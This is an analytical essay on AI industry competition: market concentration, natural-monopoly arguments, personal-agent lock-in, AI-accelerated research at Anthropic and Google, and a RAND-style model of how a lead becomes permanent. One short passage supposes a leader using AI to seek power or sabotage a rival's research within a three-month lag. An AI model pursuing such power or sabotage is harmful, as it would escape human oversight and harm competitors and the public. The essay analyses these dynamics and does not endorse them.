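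The OpenRouter data also show a highly concentrated market. In the median week, ten model versions took 88% of the paid revenue. Over the year to May 2026, only three developers had more than 5% each. Anthropic earned the most in 106 of 116 weeks, and other developers overtook it only briefly. Its share ranged between a third and two thirds.

OpenAI held the top score on Epoch's capability index for most of those 116 weeks, so having the highest-scoring model didn't bring in the most money. Programming probably explains much of the difference, since it makes up half of OpenRouter's traffic and Claude is particularly good at it. Anthropic also released often, putting out eight of the period's 30 frontier versions, typically a week after a rival's.

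Zhang and colleagues describe the market as a "persistent oligopoly without tipping." A market tips when a company's size attracts more customers until it has nearly all of them. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and three equal companies score 0.33. OpenRouter averaged 0.35 in early 2026. Its customers have gathered around a few developers, especially one, but the others have survived.

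### Who has the customers in 2026?

Anthropic quickly overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. In early March, OpenAI was still ahead, with sales running at more than $25 billion a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. They reached $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). By the third quarter Anthropic was well ahead on reported revenue, though the two companies count cloud sales differently.

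This fivefold growth in five months can support either view of the race. It shows that customers can gather around one developer very quickly. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI had started with more revenue, more users and the best-known product in the industry, so another developer could presumably overtake Anthropic.

Anthropic's lead is clearest in business coding. The investment firm InterCapital puts Claude's share of companies' coding work at 42 to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. InterCapital doesn't name the survey behind these numbers, and the range is wide, so they are only a rough guide.

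OpenAI is stronger with consumers. It has nearly 100 million paying users, while Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers over the year to September 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that analyzes private companies. The two counts aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that businesses and consumers are partly separate markets led by different companies. One developer could come to dominate one of these markets while the other remained competitive.

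Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so it matters how much of its revenue comes from a few of them. According to Sacra's account of Anthropic's amended stock-market filing, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of the year's revenue. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, and 21% in the third quarter. Big customers are also the most able to leave. Testing a new model and adapting software to it costs roughly the same for a small buyer as for a large one, so a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year recovers that cost much sooner.

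So far these customers have stayed and spent more. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers now spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. This is consistent with the rapid decline of individual versions, because customers can move from one Claude model to the next. The figure is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because a company that spends nine times as much on Claude may also have increased its spending on GPT twentyfold.

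Profits are harder to compare. Futurum reported in June that Anthropic expected positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028, sooner than OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic had already generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing very fast, and a single weak generation of models could stop that growth.

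### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some industries end up with one supplier because one company can serve everybody more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Water supply is an example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that C(Q₁ + Q₂) is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), however production is split between two companies.

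In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that AI has some of these characteristics. Training a model costs far more than using it to answer a question, so the average cost of an answer falls as a developer gets more customers. The biggest developer could then charge less than its competitors and still recover its training costs.

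Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made a related case in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a paper on the market for large AI models. In a summary for the economics institute INET, they described fierce competition among at least 14 companies in October 2024, but asked whether a few companies would come to dominate AI, as happened with digital platforms. They argue that economies of scale and scope make this more likely. Economies of scope are savings from using one asset for several purposes, as when the same model writes code and answers legal questions. They also worry about companies that own several stages of production. Google, for instance, designs its own chips, rents out computing power and builds models.

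High training costs are another obstacle for newcomers. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* cites estimates that Google spent $650 million training a Gemini model and that the cost of training the most advanced models doubles every six months. Newcomers also have less free text to train on, because many websites now block AI companies.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that running ChatGPT for its users cost around $5 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On these numbers, training costs are too small to keep out a well-funded competitor. History also supports their argument. In 2017, Google had the money, the computers and the transformer, and looked like the obvious future monopolist, but two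 startups overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that following the leader costs a company much less than leading. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and about 20 months later DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. As methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, and they use an estimate that it halves about every eight months. They compare this to a railroad industry in which the price of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company to build a line wouldn't have kept its monopoly for long.

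The two sides' cost estimates are consistent, because one is for training at the frontier and the other is for reaching a fixed level of capability. Suppose the cost of a frontier training run doubles every six months, while the cost of matching an existing model halves every eight. A developer that stays six months behind the leader then pays about 30% of what the leader pays for its latest run, and one that stays a year behind pays about 9%.

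However, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version six months behind the frontier gets only about a quarter of the leader's share if both charge the same. A follower can compensate by charging less, but their estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price vary almost threefold. At the low end, a follower that charges a tenth of the leader's price will sell slightly more than the leader but earn only about an eighth as much. At the high end, a follower charging that price will earn more than the leader.

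A larger problem is that Goldstein and Salib count only the final training run. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing for research in 2025 as on final runs for the versions they released. OpenAI's research computing cost $8.3 billion, close to two thirds of its $13 billion in revenue. Anthropic's spending on future models in the first half of 2026 was about 60% of its revenue. Goldstein and Salib answer a similar objection about DeepSeek by arguing that once someone has done the research, others don't need to repeat it. That is fair for followers, but a company that wants to lead has to pay for its own experiments.

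These costs limit how many developers can afford to compete at the frontier. Suppose each must spend $20 billion a year on research, roughly Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, and keeps 60 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to run its models. A market worth $100 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic and OpenAI were earning together in the third quarter, can support three developers. A market worth $300 billion can support nine if research budgets stay the same. But if developers spend the extra income trying to outdo each other, as they have so far, the larger market will still support only three.

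Rapid obsolescence also makes entry harder. Because a version earns most of its money within months, Zhang and colleagues calculate that its sales have to reach an annual rate of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. For a $1 billion training run, that is around $3 billion a year. Anthropic can move existing customers to its new model almost at once, while a newcomer has to find customers first. So although fast turnover forces established developers to keep improving their models, it also protects them from companies that don't yet have customers.

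Size seems to matter much less for running models than for developing them. Independent hosting companies run open-weight models and compete with the developers that made them. Across 43 such models, the developer typically charged almost four times as much as the cheapest independent host. Small companies couldn't undercut developers like this if running a model cheaply required enormous scale. Closed models such as Claude may be different, since their developers' costs aren't public.

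Goldstein and Salib are therefore probably right that AI is not a natural monopoly, but their argument does not rule out a natural oligopoly. Their argument is strongest for customers who can wait six months. Research may cost so much that only two or three companies can supply customers who need the best model available.

Access to money could reduce that number further. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that whichever company listed its shares first would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The cloud companies that supply Anthropic also have a reason to keep it independent of any one of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held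 mainly by "strategic business partners," who can therefore profit from its growth without controlling it.

An AI company can drop out of frontier development permanently even if no company can secure a permanent lead. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls the competition an "existential race to capture market share." A developer that falls behind for a year may lose its customers, then its investors and its best researchers, and never return to the frontier. If this kept happening and no new developers entered, the competition could gradually end because too few remained.

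### Do more users make a better product?

Market power can also come from network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A social network is the standard example, because people join to reach the other members. Chatbots lack this direct benefit, since a lawyer who uses Claude to review contracts gains nothing directly when a stranger starts using it.

The argument for network effects in AI is that more users produce more conversations, developers train better models on those conversations, and better models attract more users. Goldstein and Salib think this was plausible while progress depended mainly on collecting human text. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks with checkable answers. Engineers build those tasks, so a company with few users can build good ones.

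Users may still be more valuable than this suggests. A developer with millions of customers can see what they want done and where its models fail. When a coding agent finishes a job, the customer's own tests often show whether the code works, which is close to the checkable result that reinforcement learning needs. Privacy promises limit how much of this data a developer can use, but even small improvements from usage data might matter if they continued for long enough.

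The industry's record is some evidence against a strong effect from conversations with users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic made a model that businesses preferred. If those conversations were decisive, Anthropic should have found that very hard.

Even strong network effects don't always produce one winner. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube coexist with Facebook, and that MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook arrived. They note that the effects are weakest where customers can easily use several products at once, as OpenRouter's customers commonly do. A software company that already sends some work to each of three developers can move the rest of it in an afternoon.

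### Switching costs and personal agents

Arbel and Tokson describe a widespread belief in the industry that users treat models as interchangeable. They cite a senior Google engineer's internal memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI." A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides and say that moats may yet emerge.

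A business that switches models has to check that the new one works on its own tasks, then change its instructions and software to suit it. This work delays switching but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even on OpenRouter, customers' response to a better model takes five and a half weeks to reach half its eventual size. A company whose staff have spent two years building their work around one developer's tools may take much longer, but nobody has published good measurements of how much longer.

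Personal agents could make it harder for ordinary people to switch developers. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's Muse competes directly with Dots. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half.

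After a year, such an agent might know a family's food allergies, which bills to pay automatically and which relatives to remind about a birthday. Someone who switched agents would have to reconnect every account and teach the new one all of this again. People therefore have more to lose by leaving the longer they use an agent. A rival's model would then need to be much better, not just a few points higher on an index, to win them over.

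Agents are also harder to use side by side than chatbots. It is easy to ask both ChatGPT and Claude the same question, but two agents with permission to book flights might book the same trip twice. Most people would probably pick one. Network effects could then appear if shops and airlines designed their websites for the most popular agent first.

Users have ways around this lock-in. A new agent could read the same inbox and calendar as the old one and learn most of what it needs in minutes. Better AI might make switching easier, since one agent could move the user's accounts to another. The companies that control email, calendars and payments could prevent this by denying rival agents access, but regulators could require them to grant it. Dots and Muse are too new for anyone to know how many users will stay when a better agent appears.

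If personal agents do lock most consumers in to one company, that company may be well behind the most capable developers. Meta already has billions of users on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, although its best model was months behind the leaders' in August 2026.

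## What happens to a lead when AI speeds up AI research?

An ordinary company can turn a lead into revenue and spend the revenue on research. An AI developer may also be able to use its product to do the research, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics can help build its successor. If this recursive self-improvement goes far enough, the leading developer could widen its lead even though its customers are free to leave and its rivals copy what it sells.

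### Which research jobs can AI do?

Researchers who build a model choose what to investigate, design experiments, write the code for them, run them and decide what the results mean. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, add that before the final run that produces a named model, companies generate training data and train models they never release.

AI took over the more routine tasks first. The research organization Forethought described AI systems that could help write code, analyze papers and generate training data but struggled with longer and vaguer tasks. In autumn 2026, METR found that AI at Anthropic still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), researchers there reported "signs of life," which suggested that such contributions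 could come soon.

Work still done by people limits the speed-up. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that time to zero, the project goes only twice as fast. But research could still accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, and in May METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### Why progress could accelerate or fade

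Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would amount to more or faster AI researchers, who would improve the software again. On the other hand, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort:

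r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of total research effort

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given number of chips, and total effort includes all past research. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is less than 1.

Suppose AI systems doing research have just doubled the efficiency of their own software, so they now do twice as much work each month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The first doubling in the table takes a year.

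| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than three and a half years. That can't happen, so something else would have to stop the process, such as a physical limit on software efficiency. In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden include the distance to that limit in their model. They also allow for diminishing returns when many AIs work in parallel, since a thousand copies of one researcher may all have the same idea.

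Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which in this formula is r = 1. But values close to 1 would look like steady growth for a long time. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and an outsider with noisy data might need several doublings to notice the acceleration.

Eth and Davidson conclude from the record of past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but that record is poor evidence. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions, it says, could change an estimate nearly tenfold. A much smaller error could change whether r is above or below 1, and so whether the feedback overcomes diminishing returns. Epoch also thinks that most of the progress may have come from better training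 data, and nobody knows whether AI researchers could keep improving the data at the same rate.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

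With this formula, ten times as much labor and the same computing power make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A shortage of chips also makes runaway progress harder, because each doubling of software adds only 0.55 of a doubling to the speed of research. Progress therefore accelerates only if 0.55 × r is greater than 1, or r is above about 1.8.

Eth and Davidson suggest possible ways around this bottleneck. Better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments. If the compute needed per experiment halved every time software efficiency doubled, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and r would again only need to exceed 1.

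Some discoveries require large experiments, however. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which already had enough memory, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became crucial when developers built larger models. Even many AI researchers might have overlooked it if they were restricted to small experiments.

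Eth and Davidson also note that training a model from scratch takes months. If training takes three months, a developer whose algorithms improve every week will be using AI researchers built with three-month-old algorithms, unless it can update its existing models or shorten the training.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is less than outsiders typically estimated. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if finding a good algorithm takes far more computing power than using it. In that case, a follower needs far less computing power if it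 can learn the leader's methods than if it has to find them itself.

### A three-month lead

Suppose two developers each gain 14 points a year on a capability index and the leader is three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. Suppose also that when a developer's AI reaches a certain score, it becomes good enough at research to quadruple the developer's rate of improvement to 56 points a year.

The leader reaches that score first. Over the next three months it gains 14 points, while the follower gains the 3.5 points it needs to reach the same score. The gap has grown from 3.5 points to 14, but the time lag is still three months, because the follower has just reached the score the leader had three months ago. If both then gain 56 points a year, the gap and the lag stay the same.

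The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Situation | Gap when the follower speeds up | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers speed up fourfold | 14 points | 3 months |
| Diffusion lets the follower speed up a month sooner | 9 points | 2 months |
| The leader withholds its methods, so the follower approaches the threshold at two-thirds of its old speed | 21 points | 4.5 months |
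| The leader has more computing power, so the follower speeds up only threefold | 14 points, and 28 a year later | 3 months, and 6 a year later |

In the long run, the computing advantage is the most valuable to the leader because the follower's lag keeps growing for as long as the advantage lasts. Withholding methods delays the follower only once, unless the leader keeps withholding new ones.

The example uses a single jump in speed, but the same reasoning applies if progress keeps accelerating. A follower that goes through the same stages three months later stays three months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in those three months. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, a three-month lead is initially about a quarter of a doubling. By the end of the eighth doubling, which takes about a month, the leader is more than two doublings ahead.

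How much the leader can do in those three months depends on whether research or the physical world limits its plans. At four times the old speed, three months of research produce what used to take a year. Construction still takes about as long as before, and elections and court cases don't speed up either. A leader seeking power through AI might have time to sabotage a rival's research, but not to outgrow another country's economy.

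A lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible within the lag. If the leader doesn't act within those three months, it still has its 14 points, but its rival now has every defense that the leader's AI could have designed three months earlier.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

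The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR relied more on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion.

The unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to defend the view that progress was steady apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see the trend that way. If that view is wrong, the public scores understated how fast at least one developer was improving.

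METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

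Tadepalli objects that Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips. Counting those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The objection doesn't change METR's estimate of the speed-up, but it means fewer rivals could match it. They can buy similar AI help for the price of a subscription, but the chips cost billions of dollars.

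In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step how much more productive the researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double.
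2. Better algorithms take both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor has grown, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 3², or nine, times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labor is needed to keep up the pace.

With less extreme assumptions in the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labor, then raises the estimate to about ten because of the third step. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve. A tenfold gain would mean each researcher got ten days of work done every day, which would help a company far more than hiring ten times as many people.

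The staff's answers are weak evidence for this figure. METR wrote in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats even a fourfold gain as very unlikely. Tadepalli's objection also makes such a large gain unnecessary, because if labor and computing power for experiments grew together, doubling or tripling both would be enough to make algorithms improve two or three times as fast.

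Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still significant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

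Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its amended stock-market filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models, so the announcement is partly a forecast. Whether observed progress is 1.9 or 2 times the earlier rate hardly matters to a rival trying to keep up.

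Google DeepMind found no such speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

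Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Google may have sped up in between, but AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may do more of the work every year just to keep progress at the same pace. A measured index is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview, so Google remains the main counterexample to METR's finding, at least up to October.

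### Does it help the leader or everyone?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's statements are consistent with this. If several developers are speeding up at once, none of them has found a secret that the others lack.

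AI can speed up research at several companies at once, because developers sell the tools that make research faster. For example, Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude while building their own models. The leader still has an advantage because it can use a new model before selling it and can run far more copies than its customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary customers do.

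A company's progress may also have sped up long before people got excited about it. Epoch AI finds that the record score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. According to a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, this acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025 and then stayed fairly steady, as OpenAI's had.

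The commenter suggests that this may be the same gain from training models to reason, reaching Anthropic about a year later. Each company seems to have doubled its own speed once, and the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up twice.

An industry's total growth can accelerate even when no single company's does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic, which was growing faster, came to make up a larger share of it.

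METR and nostalgebraist both think that something other than AI helped to start Anthropic's acceleration, but they differ over what has kept the pace high since. One would expect a single improvement in training to produce a jump followed by a straight line. A growing contribution from AI could also produce that pattern, if Cotra is right that AI has to help more and more just to hold progress at the new speed. METR's view deserves more weight because METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but its 80% figure is still a guess.

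If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI doubled its speed about a year before Anthropic did and led for most of that year, but Anthropic eventually made the same gain and caught up. That history is encouraging for companies that are behind. A twofold speed-up that lasts a year is much less than an intelligence explosion, but it is the closest thing to a real test of the three-month example.

The November 2026 results also suggest that Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up. If Anthropic were gaining 28 points a year and OpenAI 14, Anthropic would pull ahead by more than a point a month after catching up, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied. Google, which had measured no acceleration, was eight points behind Fable with its October model, Gemini 4 Argon. Three companies and one month of scores can't establish a pattern. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it adds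 other developers' models to the analysis, but METR attributes the difference to possible problems in comparing Anthropic's scores with those of others, so 1.4 is not an estimate of how much the whole industry has sped up.

Even if AI speeds up research for every developer, one that is short of chips could fall further behind. Epoch AI notes that such a developer already finds it harder to run experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, a follower with equally good human researchers and a tenth of the leader's computing power progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. But AI systems that do research also run on chips. If they did all the work, the follower would have only a tenth of the labor as well, and its speed would drop to 10% of the leader's.

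Automating AI research affects Chinese developers much more than it affects OpenAI or Google. The three leading American companies can all buy or make enough chips to run large numbers of automated researchers, so they might stay within weeks or months of one another. Chinese developers have far fewer chips because of export controls, and automation would make that shortage a greater disadvantage.

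Copying would still limit how far behind followers fell. In the simple model of catch-up, where copying closes a share d of the gap each year, the time lag can't settle above 1/d years, however fast the leader goes. If d is 1, a rate of 100% a year, the follower ends up at most a year behind. If the leader stops selling its best models and d falls to a quarter, the limit rises to four years. At the speeds in the three-month example, a four-year lag would be 224 points, whereas the whole distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is about 50.

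## Under what conditions does an early lead become permanent?

Faster research and higher income can widen a lead, while copying narrows it. Sytsma's RAND report uses a mathematical model to work out which effect is stronger when two economic blocs, such as the United States and China with their respective allies, are both adopting AGI. One bloc starts slightly ahead, and its lead either fades or becomes a decisive economic advantage.

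According to Sytsma, a large enough shock or a well-timed policy could still end such an advantage. But a follower that invests and copies, as followers normally do, keeps falling further behind.

### How the gaps feed one another

The model tracks four gaps between the leading bloc and the following bloc. The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of labor produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it. The deployment gap is the difference in how much work each bloc assigns to AI, which matters because even a very capable AI adds little to income if few businesses use it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centers and electricity that run the AI. The capital gap covers everything else that production requires, such as factories and vehicles.

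Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so equal blocs have a gap of 0. A gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

The table lists the main feedbacks and their strength per year.

| Feedback | Symbol | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying shrinks the technology gap, or AI-driven research widens it | λx | −0.30 to 0.50 |
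| The follower catches up in using AI | λz | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| The follower catches up in building hardware | λh | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| The leader learns from using AI and improves its technology | β | 0 to 1 |
| Better technology leads people to use AI more | ρ | 0 to 1 |
| Higher income pays for more hardware | μ | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative value means that the gap shrinks if nothing else acts on it. With λx at −0.2, a technology gap halves in about three and a half years. With β at 0.9, a deployment gap of 1 adds 0.9 to the technology gap in a year. When hardware is plentiful, two equations matter:

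yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips can run. The hardware gap then replaces the deployment gap in the technology equation, and it has an equation of its own:

yearly change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

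The leader also gets a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. Once that fades, the feedbacks alone determine what happens.

In the model, λx represents the effect of recursive self-improvement on the technology gap, minus the effect of the follower's copying. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger, and the leader always pulls away eventually. The leader can also pull away when λx is negative, even though the technology gap would then close if left alone.

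### Divergence without recursive self-improvement

Suppose hardware is plentiful. The leader uses more AI than the follower, learns from using it, builds better AI as a result, and then finds more uses for it. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. The gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side measures how strongly the loop pushes the blocs apart, and the right side measures how quickly the follower closes the two gaps. In Sytsma's flywheel case, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is therefore 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the blocs diverge.

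A deployment gap of 1 sustains a technology gap of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, which in turn sustains a deployment gap of about 20. Both gaps grow because this loop can sustain a far larger gap than the one it started with.

With scarce hardware, the leader has to buy more chips before it can use more AI. Its higher income pays for them, it learns from the extra AI they run, and the better technology raises its income again. The gaps widen if

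βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here μ also appears on the right-hand side, because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. The hardware gap therefore closes more slowly than it would with λh alone.

Sytsma's stable-gap case has weaker loops, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4, μ at 0.05 and all three λ values at −0.15. With scarce hardware, these values give 0.01 against 0.015, and the blocs converge. With plentiful hardware, they would give 0.08 against 0.0225, and the blocs would diverge. A chip shortage can therefore keep the follower from falling further and further behind, provided the leader can't buy its way out of the shortage too quickly.

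The table adds a case in which AI progress reaches a limit, and shows how fast the gaps eventually grow or shrink under the equations.

| Case | Hardware | Pushing apart | Pulling together | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | Plentiful | 0.81 | 0.04 | Doubles every year |
| Flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Stable gap | Plentiful | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Doubles every 5 years |
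| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.01 | 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |
| Scaling wall | Plentiful | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Halves every 4 years |
| Scaling wall | Scarce | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Halves every 3 years |

How fast a gap changes can matter more than whether it eventually closes. In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, the follower catches up, but its disadvantage takes 32 years to halve, so the prospect of catching up would be little comfort to a government in that position.

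The model also covers the case where investment takes years to flow to the more productive bloc. This lag delays the income gap but doesn't stop a technology gap that is already widening.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks are, so Sytsma drew random values from the ranges above and ran 4,000 simulations. The simulations covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment.

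About 20% of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. The leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% of runs with a two-year head start and fast investment. With a gap that large, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten.

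A longer head start thus makes extreme dominance within 20 years more likely, but it hardly affects whether the leader pulls away at all, because neither of the two conditions includes the size of the starting lead. If the feedbacks are strong enough, even a tiny lead grows without limit, whereas in the usual picture of the race the winner has to arrive clearly first.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average. In another 80, the leader reached that gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and in only two through the flywheel alone, because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of chips.

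### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and about 62% of that range is positive. In most runs, Sytsma therefore assumed that recursive self-improvement outpaces copying and continues to do so for 20 years. There is still little evidence that AI research is self-reinforcing to that degree.

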